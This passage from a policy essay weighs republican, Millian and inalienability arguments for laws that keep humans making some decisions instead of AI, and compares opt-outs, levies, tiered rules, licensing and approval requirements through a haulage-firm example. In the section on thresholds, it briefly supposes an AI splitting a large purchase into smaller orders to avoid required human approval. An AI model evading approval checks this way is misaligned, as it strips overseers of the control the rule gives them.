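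The retiree's arrangement is even easier to defend on this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. The retiree's AI is in Bob's position. The man who gave up his veto, by contrast, has handed over control of everything he owns and cannot get it back with any amount of notice. If a supplier can alter his AI, he has also given that supplier power over him that he cannot control. Republicans therefore have good reason to make delegation revocable, but not to make people approve each decision.

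*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, both individually and politically. If so, users need ways to hold the people who control AI to account, but it doesn't follow that they should have to make more decisions themselves.

A government that enforced a mandate could become a master too. Pettit and others argue that citizens must be able to contest officials' decisions, so officials must give public reasons and anyone affected must be able to take an objection to an impartial forum. The 30 hauliers who lost the vote should be able to do this, and an owner who can work only with AI's help after a stroke should have a real chance of winning. But even a government under perfect popular control could regulate every detail of people's lives. Most people would hate to live under it, so freedom from interference has to count for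 something as well, though republicans have not settled how much.

### Votes, juries and marriages

Democracies already do not let people hand over certain decisions. Ellerman (2008) argues in *Inalienable rights and liberal-contractarian theories of justice* that the best historical defences of slavery and autocracy appealed to consent, and that democratic and anti-slavery movements answered that people have rights they cannot transfer even if they want to. If Ellerman is right, democracy depends on a limit to freedom of contract.

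Some of these limits have exceptions. Nobody may sell a vote, but Britain lets a voter who will be away on polling day appoint a proxy. A juror may not send a friend in her place, but Montana lets stand-ins complete the wedding of some couples who cannot attend, provided the couple themselves have agreed to marry. A voter may also ask an AI whom to support and mark her ballot accordingly, because the law protects her right to decide but cannot make her work out the choice herself.

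In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), the American legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman considered several reasons for banning transfers, including economic problems such as harm to third parties, the distribution of wealth, and the proper working of a democracy. Vote-selling shows how the economic and democratic reasons can combine. Suppose a town has 100,000 voters, and a builder wants a contract that will cost each of them $500. One vote almost never decides an election, so people might sell theirs for $20. The builder can then buy a majority for about $1 million and win a contract worth $50 million. Each seller is right that her own vote makes no difference, yet she ends up $480 worse off, and people who refused to sell lose $500.

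This reason could also apply to private delegation if many people each gave up a little influence and someone else accumulated it. Suppliers whose models direct the spending or investment of millions of people might be in the builder's position. The reason doesn't apply to an owner who delegates the pricing of a load of timber, because the owner had no share of public power to give away.

Krawiec (2009) describes transfers that the law forbids because they are so closely tied to a person's rights and responsibilities in the community, not because they are harmful. Mill made a similar point about voting in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), calling it a trust because a voter exercises power over other people. Jurors also exercise such power. The retiree exercises almost none when she picks a bond fund. The haulage firm exercises some when it dismisses a driver, so the case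 for keeping a human involved is stronger there than in pricing.

Running a business may also train people for citizenship. In *On Liberty*, Mill listed juries, local government, and businesses run by voluntary associations as places where people learn to manage common affairs. But here too, he wanted the state to leave this work to people rather than force it on them.

Even compulsory jury service has opponents. The Cato Institute published a proposal to replace the "jury draft" with paid volunteers, which argued that the draft violates freedom and taxes jurors by paying them less than their time is worth. Most people think trial by one's fellow citizens justifies requiring a few days in court. Managing her own savings would take the retiree 100 hours a year, or more than twelve working days, for as long as she had any money, without giving anyone else a benefit like a jury trial.

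### Selling a part of oneself

In *Market-Inalienability*, the American legal scholar Margaret Radin (1987) gave a more personal reason for limiting transfers. She argued that some things should not be for sale, although people may give some of them away. She thought that treating parts of a person's life as goods with a price encourages people to see them as detachable and replaceable. Her examples of what is integral to a person include work, politics, family and moral commitments. She also held that if freedom includes proper self-development, bans that foster such development can make people freer.

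Delegation isn't a sale of this kind, because the retiree pays a fee to have her trades made and doesn't sell any part of her character. But some of Radin's concern applies to decisions at home. A father who lets his AI decide when to call his daughter and what to say has lost part of their relationship, even if she enjoys the calls. He should probably stop, but whether the law should make him stop is a separate question. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against the belief that the state isn't really coercing a person when it forces him to do something for his own good, since his true self would have agreed to it.

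Radin was herself cautious about bans in an unequal world, where allowing a limited market may sometimes be better. A mother with two jobs might use AI to deal with school forms, benefit claims and her landlord. Richer families have long paid accountants, lawyers and assistants to do such things. Requiring her to make all these decisions herself, for the sake of her self-development, would mostly leave her less time to sleep.

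### One person among millions

The retiree can say that her own AI makes no difference to democracy, whatever delegation does to it overall. The people who sold their votes could say the same, so this cannot be a complete defence. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by too little to notice. Together they cause agony, and hardly anyone would excuse them on the grounds that each did so little.

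The size of her contribution still matters to whether a ban is worth its cost. Suppose 50 million people delegate as she does, each gains $3,400 a year, and together they do damage to self-government that citizens would pay $20 billion a year to avoid. Her share of the damage is $400. A ban would destroy $170 billion of benefits to prevent $20 billion of harm. Some people would deny that anyone can put a price on self-government. If the damage were $500 billion, the ban would be worth it, but anyone who wants to stop her has to give a reason to think the damage is that large, and there is little evidence that it is.

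She is also less blameworthy than the comparison with torturers suggests. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe works mainly through jobs, taxes and the staffing of the state. The retiree was never paid to manage her savings, so her government loses no income tax when she stops. She still votes, and the state never depended on her to do this work. If she dismisses a human adviser to hire the AI, she contributes a little to the mechanism, but no more than she would by switching to a cheap index fund.

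Loss of political power is clearly a harm to others, and in that sense the argument satisfies Mill's principle. But in *On Liberty*, Mill also discusses constructive injury, which a person causes to society without breaking any specific duty to the public or perceptibly hurting any other individual. He thought this "inconvenience is one which society can afford to bear" for the sake of freedom. He might have made an exception for an injury that could destroy free government, though he would surely have wanted evidence first.

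Mill's example of drunkenness suggests that limits on delegation are easier to defend when the person delegating holds public power. He wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A judge, a general or a tax official who hands decisions to an AI gives away power that belongs to the public, so they cannot claim the liberty that the retiree claims over her savings. Some very large firms are similar, because a company that employs 200,000 people or runs a country's electricity network can, with a single decision, change how much a government needs its citizens. The family firm with a dozen lorries cannot do this alone. A thousand such firms together might, but a legislator who restricts the firm for that reason should give its owners some evidence that they would.

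## Opt-in, opt-out, tiered and priced rules

A legislature that wants people to keep making some decisions themselves can restrict delegation only for those who opt in, let people opt out, restrict only some decisions, or charge firms for delegating. All of these leave more choice than a ban, but those who don't delegate are still at a competitive disadvantage if rivals can do so cheaply.

### Labels and pledges

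An opt-in mandate binds only those who sign up to it, so the retiree and the hauliers who prefer AI have nothing to complain about. The simplest kind is a pledge. A haulier promises that a person will price every load, submits to inspections, and puts a "human-decided" label on his quotes. His rivals carry on as before, so the pledge helps him only if enough customers will pay more to have a person set the price.

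In the example of 100 haulage firms, if everyone else delegates, keeping decisions human is worth about $5,100 a month to an owner who values them, while delegating is worth $11,000. His customers would have to pay him another $5,900 a month to make up the difference, or about $23 on each of his 260 loads. If all 70 owners who value human decisions took the pledge and the other 30 delegated, about $12 a load would be enough. The first firms to adopt the label therefore need the largest premium.

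Labels that identify human work could keep some human therapists and tutors in business while doing almost nothing for hauliers. People pay extra for free-range eggs because they care how the hen lived. They may also care a good deal about who listens to their troubles or marks their daughter's essay, but few customers care who priced a load of timber.

An opt-in rule can also help a person limit his own future choices. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. Someone who fears drifting into letting an AI run his life could similarly ask his bank to reject any payment he hasn't approved in person.

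### Agreements that bind once enough people join

A conditional agreement binds nobody until enough people have signed, so a haulier who joins need not fear being the only one to price loads by hand. Some American states have made such an agreement to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined hold a majority of all electoral votes.

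Suppose the hauliers' agreement takes effect only when 70 firms have signed. If all 70 owners who value human decisions sign, each gets $11,300 a month, compared with $11,000 when everyone delegates. An owner who refuses keeps the agreement from taking effect and gets $11,000 like everybody else, so he does better to sign. With a threshold of 67, three of the 70 could stay out and make about $14,350 each while the others held back from delegating, and everyone would want to be one of the three. The agreement works best when it needs every willing owner, but then a single owner who refuses anyway can block it.

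Even if the contract takes effect, a member could gain about $3,150 a month by breaking it, so it needs a penalty larger than that. It also needs an exemption from competition law. A legislature could provide both and still bind only the firms that signed. A follower of Nozick should have little objection to the contract itself, though the 70 firms that signed might resent the 30 that didn't and that profit from their restraint.

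### Free exemptions

An opt-out mandate binds everyone who has not claimed an exemption. Among the hauliers, it cannot keep the rule in place for the 70 who want it while letting the other 30 leave. Once the 30 opt out, a firm that delegates makes $14,500 a month, while staying human is worth only $11,300 to an owner who values it. The 70 therefore opt out too, and all 100 end up with the $11,000 they would have had without a law.

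Making the exemption tiresome to claim would only slow this down. If the paperwork cost $5,000, the next owner to leave would recover that in less than two months. The 70 would stay only if leaving cost them something every month.

### The 48-hour week

Britain has had an opt-out of this kind since 1998. Its working-time rules limit work to an average of 48 hours a week, normally measured over 17 weeks, but a worker may agree in writing to work longer. According to the UK government's *Maximum weekly working hours*, the agreement must be voluntary, and an employer may not sack or mistreat anyone for refusing. A worker who has signed can cancel the agreement with between seven days' and three months' notice, depending on its terms.

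*The Impact of the Working Time Regulations on the UK labour market* (2014), a review by Britain's business department (BIS), reports that in 2011 at least one employee had opted out at 32% of workplaces, and all employees had opted out at 15%. Many employees who opted out didn't work long hours. In a 2009 survey by the employers' group CBI, 27% of firms said at least three-quarters of their staff had opted out, but only 7% said their staff regularly worked more than 48 hours a week.

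Employers seem to have collected opt-out signatures as a precaution. Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs (2003), in *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week*, studied 13 employers and found that most gave new staff the opt-out form at induction, along with other paperwork. One investment bank wrote the opt-out into its standard contract. At a car parts maker, everyone had opted out, although only five or six people consistently worked more than 48 hours. Some employers preferred the opt-out because it meant they didn't have to record hours.

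The evidence on pressure is poor but fairly consistent. In a small 2004 survey that BIS cites, 21% of people who had signed felt some compulsion from their employer. A poll in *It's about time to end the long hours opt-out* (2003), from Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, found that one in three had been given no choice. *Tech workers speak out over long hours and pressure to opt out* (2025), from the union Prospect, reported that about half of the technology workers surveyed had been asked to opt out and that many felt pressured. Both organisations were campaigning on the issue, and Prospect gives no sample size. Pressure can also come from a sense of duty to co-workers. A hospital's personnel director told Barnard and colleagues that many operating-theatre staff wanted shorter hours but felt obliged not to let each other down.

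BIS thinks that most people who work long hours choose to, because only 13% of them would accept less pay in order to work 48 hours or fewer. That figure doesn't show whether they would want a common limit, which might not reduce their pay much. Mill's factory workers, for example, expected to earn nearly the same for nine hours as for ten. In a 2001 survey, 58% of long-hours workers said they would be happy with a 48-hour limit, but only a fifth of those would still have been happy if they lost money by it. A limit without an opt-out might therefore give most long-hours workers what they want if their pay stayed about the same, but go against their wishes if it fell.

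One employer in the study by Barnard and colleagues wanted the opt-out removed. Staff at a subsidiary of a food manufacturer worked a standard week of 57½ hours and were often too tired to be productive, but they had taken out mortgages based on their overtime pay. The company thought a firm legal limit would help it negotiate shorter hours with the unions.

The British limit has broken down less completely than the one in the haulage example. The number of employees working more than 48 hours fell by 15% between 1997 and 2013, and BIS credits the rules with part of the fall, because the transport sector did not follow the trend until the rules covered it. Barnard and colleagues, writing much earlier, saw little change and considered the opt-out the main way employers had weakened the limit. They doubted that abolishing the opt-out alone would achieve much, since employers could use other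 exceptions.

### Consent under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people opt out of its protection against automated decisions. A loan applicant, for example, has the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The bank may still automate the decision if she gives explicit consent, if it is necessary for a contract with her, or if a law authorises it. When the bank relies on consent or a contract, she can still put her case, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

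This leaves her a lot of choice, because she can agree to an automated decision and keep the right to a human one later. But refusing may still put her at a disadvantage. If the bank answers consenting applicants in a minute and keeps one loan officer for everyone else, she could wait three weeks and lose the house she wanted to buy. Her consent is valid only if she gives it freely, though it is harder to object to a long wait than to a threat.

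In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have made clear that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Banks would then have needed explicit consent less often.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a later draft kept much of the rewrite but restored the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. It also moved the point about necessity into a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. Barczentewicz, who wants looser rules,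 regretted this.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Members of the European Parliament have proposed their own changes, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 of their amendments to the data protection and privacy rules. The Council and Parliament have to agree on a text before Article 22 changes.

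### A price on delegating

The state could charge each haulier that delegates $3,300 a month and share the money among the firms that keep human pricing, instead of giving free exemptions. The 30 owners who don't care who sets prices would still delegate, and they would keep $11,200 of their $14,500. Their payments would total $99,000, which would give each of the other 70 owners about $1,400 on top of the $11,300 that keeping human pricing is worth to him. None of the 70 would gain by switching, because each would give up about $12,700 for less than $11,200.

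The table gives the monthly value of each firm to its owner, in thousands of dollars, including what human decisions are worth to those who value them.

| Rule | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 | All 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, or free exemptions | 11 | 11 | 1,100 |
| Ban | 14 | 10 | 1,280 |
| Levy, shared among human-run firms | 12.7 | 11.2 | 1,226 |
| Levy kept by the state, 30 delegate | 11.3 | 11.2 | 1,127 |
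| Levy kept by the state, all delegate | 7.7 | 7.7 | 770 |

The ban produces the largest total but makes the 30 owners worse off. The levy with a rebate produces about two-thirds of the ban's gain and leaves no firm worse off than it would be with no law. This addresses the 30 owners' complaint that the majority is sacrificing them, though a strict defender of freedom of contract would still object to a tax on a bargain that harms nobody's property.

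The rebate matters because every firm in the trade may already have delegated its pricing by the time the law passes. If the state keeps the levy, an owner who delegates makes $7,700 after paying it, but would make only $5,100 if he alone went back to human pricing, so everyone might go on delegating and paying. With the rebate, the first owner to go back would collect the levies of the other 99 firms, nearly $327,000 a month. No legislature would pay him that much, but about $2,600 would be enough to bring him back.

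With the rebate, any levy between roughly $2,200 and $3,500 leaves every firm at least as well off as it would be with no law. Officials would have to find that range without knowing how each owner feels about AI. If 40 owners rather than 30 preferred AI, a levy of $3,300 would leave each of the 40 with $10,700, or $300 less than with no law. Officials would also have to catch cheats, since a firm that secretly used AI would avoid the levy and collect the rebate, gaining $4,700 a month.

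These figures leave out the effect on customers. The firms together gain $126,000 a month from the levy, or just under $5 on each of the trade's 26,000 loads. If customers lose more than that through higher prices and slower quotes, the levy does more harm than good. Unlike a ban, the levy would at least let customers in a hurry go to the 30 firms that use AI.

### Stricter rules for some decisions

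A tiered rule varies with the stakes, the kind of actor or whether someone can undo the decision. Kentucky's SB 4, a 2025 law on the public sector, varies with the stakes. Khan describes it as making human review depend on how risky an algorithmic decision is or what the system is for. An agency could therefore automate parking permits but have a person review decisions about benefits. A rule can also treat outcomes of the same kind of decision differently, requiring review for denials but not approvals. Khan reports that a 2026 Washington State law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

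Rules like these leave people free in their own affairs, because the stakes that trigger them usually fall on someone other than the person delegating. They also cause few competitive problems, since a state agency has no rivals that could take its clients.

Tiers by size are riskier in a competitive trade. Suppose a mandate covers only the 20 largest of the 100 hauliers and the other 80 delegate. Staying human is then worth $6,800 a month to a covered owner who values it, compared with $11,000 with no law. Even owners who wanted a rule for the whole trade would oppose this one. A size threshold does less damage where large and small firms don't compete, as with a national electricity network and a village shop. Exempting the retiree makes sense for the same reason.

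British working-time law lets workers in most jobs opt out of the 48-hour limit, but airline staff and most road transport workers cannot, presumably because a tired pilot or driver may kill someone else. Applied to AI, the same distinction would let a haulage firm's AI price loads but require a person to approve a route that sends a petrol tanker past a school.

### Guaranteed exits

People need less protection from decisions they can undo. A law could let the retiree delegate her investments immediately but make her wait a month before an AI could spend her savings on an annuity. It could also give her two weeks after signing up to cancel at no cost. These rules would be a small burden if she wanted the arrangement.

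The British opt-out has a more lasting guarantee, because a worker can end the opt-out even if it is in her contract. The same rule for AI would let the man who gave up his veto take it back with at most three months' notice.

Guaranteed exits don't remove the competitive penalty, because they protect the haulage firm from its AI provider but not from its rivals.

### Licensing the AI instead

Some reformers would drop the requirement for a human if an AI performs well enough. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model law for American states that would license companies to provide medical care by AI. At the highest level of autonomy, an AI could diagnose and treat patients, and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances, without a human supervising each case.

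To qualify, the AI has to match or exceed a reasonably prudent human practising in the same specialty. A new company normally starts with a two-year provisional licence, during which the state can cap its patient numbers or have physicians confirm a set number of its decisions. The human requirement ends once the results are good enough. Afterwards, the company has to report its performance every year and may lose its licence if the AI gets worse. This is close to the comparison of error rates that Lobel recommended.

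The model law presumes that AI services are allowed unless officials identify a specific safety risk supported by data. A rule that materially restricts them needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, so four members can block it. Officials must also show that no milder rule would deal with the risk. The law's stated purpose is to protect public health, not the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions. A doctor's loss of patients to a cheaper AI would not justify a restriction, because it is not a safety risk.

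Patients would gain the option of an AI provider, and they would have to acknowledge that they were choosing one. They could seek a human instead, but the law doesn't guarantee that one will be available. For care that an AI carries out under human supervision, the notice must include a warning that asking for a human review "may incur additional costs or time". If the AI took most of the routine work in a small town, the last human practice there might close, and patients who preferred it would have to travel.

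*Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them, and that the institute posted a revised version in September. It also points out that the damages cap and other provisions serve AI companies' interests as plainly as licensing can serve doctors' interests. The American Medical Association would license an AI to perform a defined clinical function, but not to practise medicine. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents some of them, fear that autonomous systems would weaken protections for patients and the human relationships on which good care depends.

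The model law contains a strong exit guarantee. Each company must plan for its own failure and, if it closes or loses its licence, transfer its patients' data within 72 hours in a form that others can use. The same rule would help a haulier whose AI provider went bankrupt.

### Approval without checking

A mandate can fail even if every firm obeys it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish three ways of involving a person. In the first, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In the second, the machine does its work and the person completes the final step. In the third, the two pass the work back and forth.

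Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which might propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. They argue that people who can only accept or reject a proposal are especially likely to trust the machine too much, grow tired or lack the courage to stop it. If something goes wrong, these people may also take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

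If a manager can satisfy an approval requirement with a click, the requirement works like a free exemption, and competition pushes firms to use it. Suppose the law requires managers at 100 firms to approve every quote an AI prepares, and managers at 30 of them click "approve" without reading. Those 30 firms keep nearly all the advantages of delegating, so they take customers from the 70 whose managers check properly, and soon the managers at those 70 start clicking too.

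Requiring the third kind of involvement would help, but Chiodo and colleagues warn that it's difficult to tell in practice which kind a system uses. A system might present the manager with a dozen questions and make no use of the answers. An inspector could instead test whether the manager catches errors. Airport security software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to an X-ray to see whether the screener notices. A regulator could slip absurd quotes into a haulier's system, such as $64 for a $640 job, and fine the firm if its manager approved too many. The checks would have to be frequent enough to be effective, and they would add to the burden of a mandate that already takes up the manager's time.

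### Splitting to stay under a threshold

Tiered rules give firms a reason to stay just below the threshold. Many French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms just under that size. If a mandate applied to hauliers with more than 50 lorries, an owner of 80 could put 40 in his wife's name. The usual remedy is to count firms under common control as one. He could still avoid the mandate by hiring a small, independent company to price his loads with AI, unless the law covered whoever makes the decision on his behalf.

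Splitting decisions to stay under a threshold is easier still. If a human has to approve any purchase above $10,000, an AI told to avoid delays could divide a $60,000 order for tyres into seven smaller ones. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A mandate would need a similar rule that adds up related decisions. A levy that rises with the number of decisions an AI makes would avoid the problem because it has no threshold, but somebody would have to count the decisions.

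### The designs compared

In the table below, the paternalism and contract columns show how much of each objection remains under each design. The other three columns show how far each design achieves what supporters of a mandate want.

| Design | Paternalism | Contract | Collective action | Coercion | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or pledge | None | None | Works only if customers pay extra | Helps the few firms that find such customers | Little effect |
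| Agreement that binds once enough join | None | Little, since only signers are bound | Can work if it needs every willing owner | Lets owners refuse together | Keeps some work human |
| Free opt-out | Little | Little | Fails if those who leave take customers | People may sign under pressure | Little effect once most have left |
| Levy with rebate | None if it protects rivals | Moderate, since delegating costs more | Works in the example, leaving out customers | Makes refusing affordable | Keeps some work human but gives officials more power |
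| Tier by stakes | Little if the stakes are other people's | Moderate for the decisions it covers | Works only if rivals face the same rule | Helps only with the decisions it covers | Strong where the decision is a public one |
| Guaranteed exit | Only for those who want to bind themselves for good | Little | No effect | Helps against a provider but not against rivals | Limits suppliers' power |
| Licence by performance | Little once the AI qualifies | Some, since unlicensed firms cannot sell | No effect | No help to those who want a human | Little effect |
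| Mandate for everyone | Strong if it is for the retiree's own good | Strong | Works if most want it and it reaches all rivals | Protects the unwilling but binds the willing | Depends on how much real work it keeps human |
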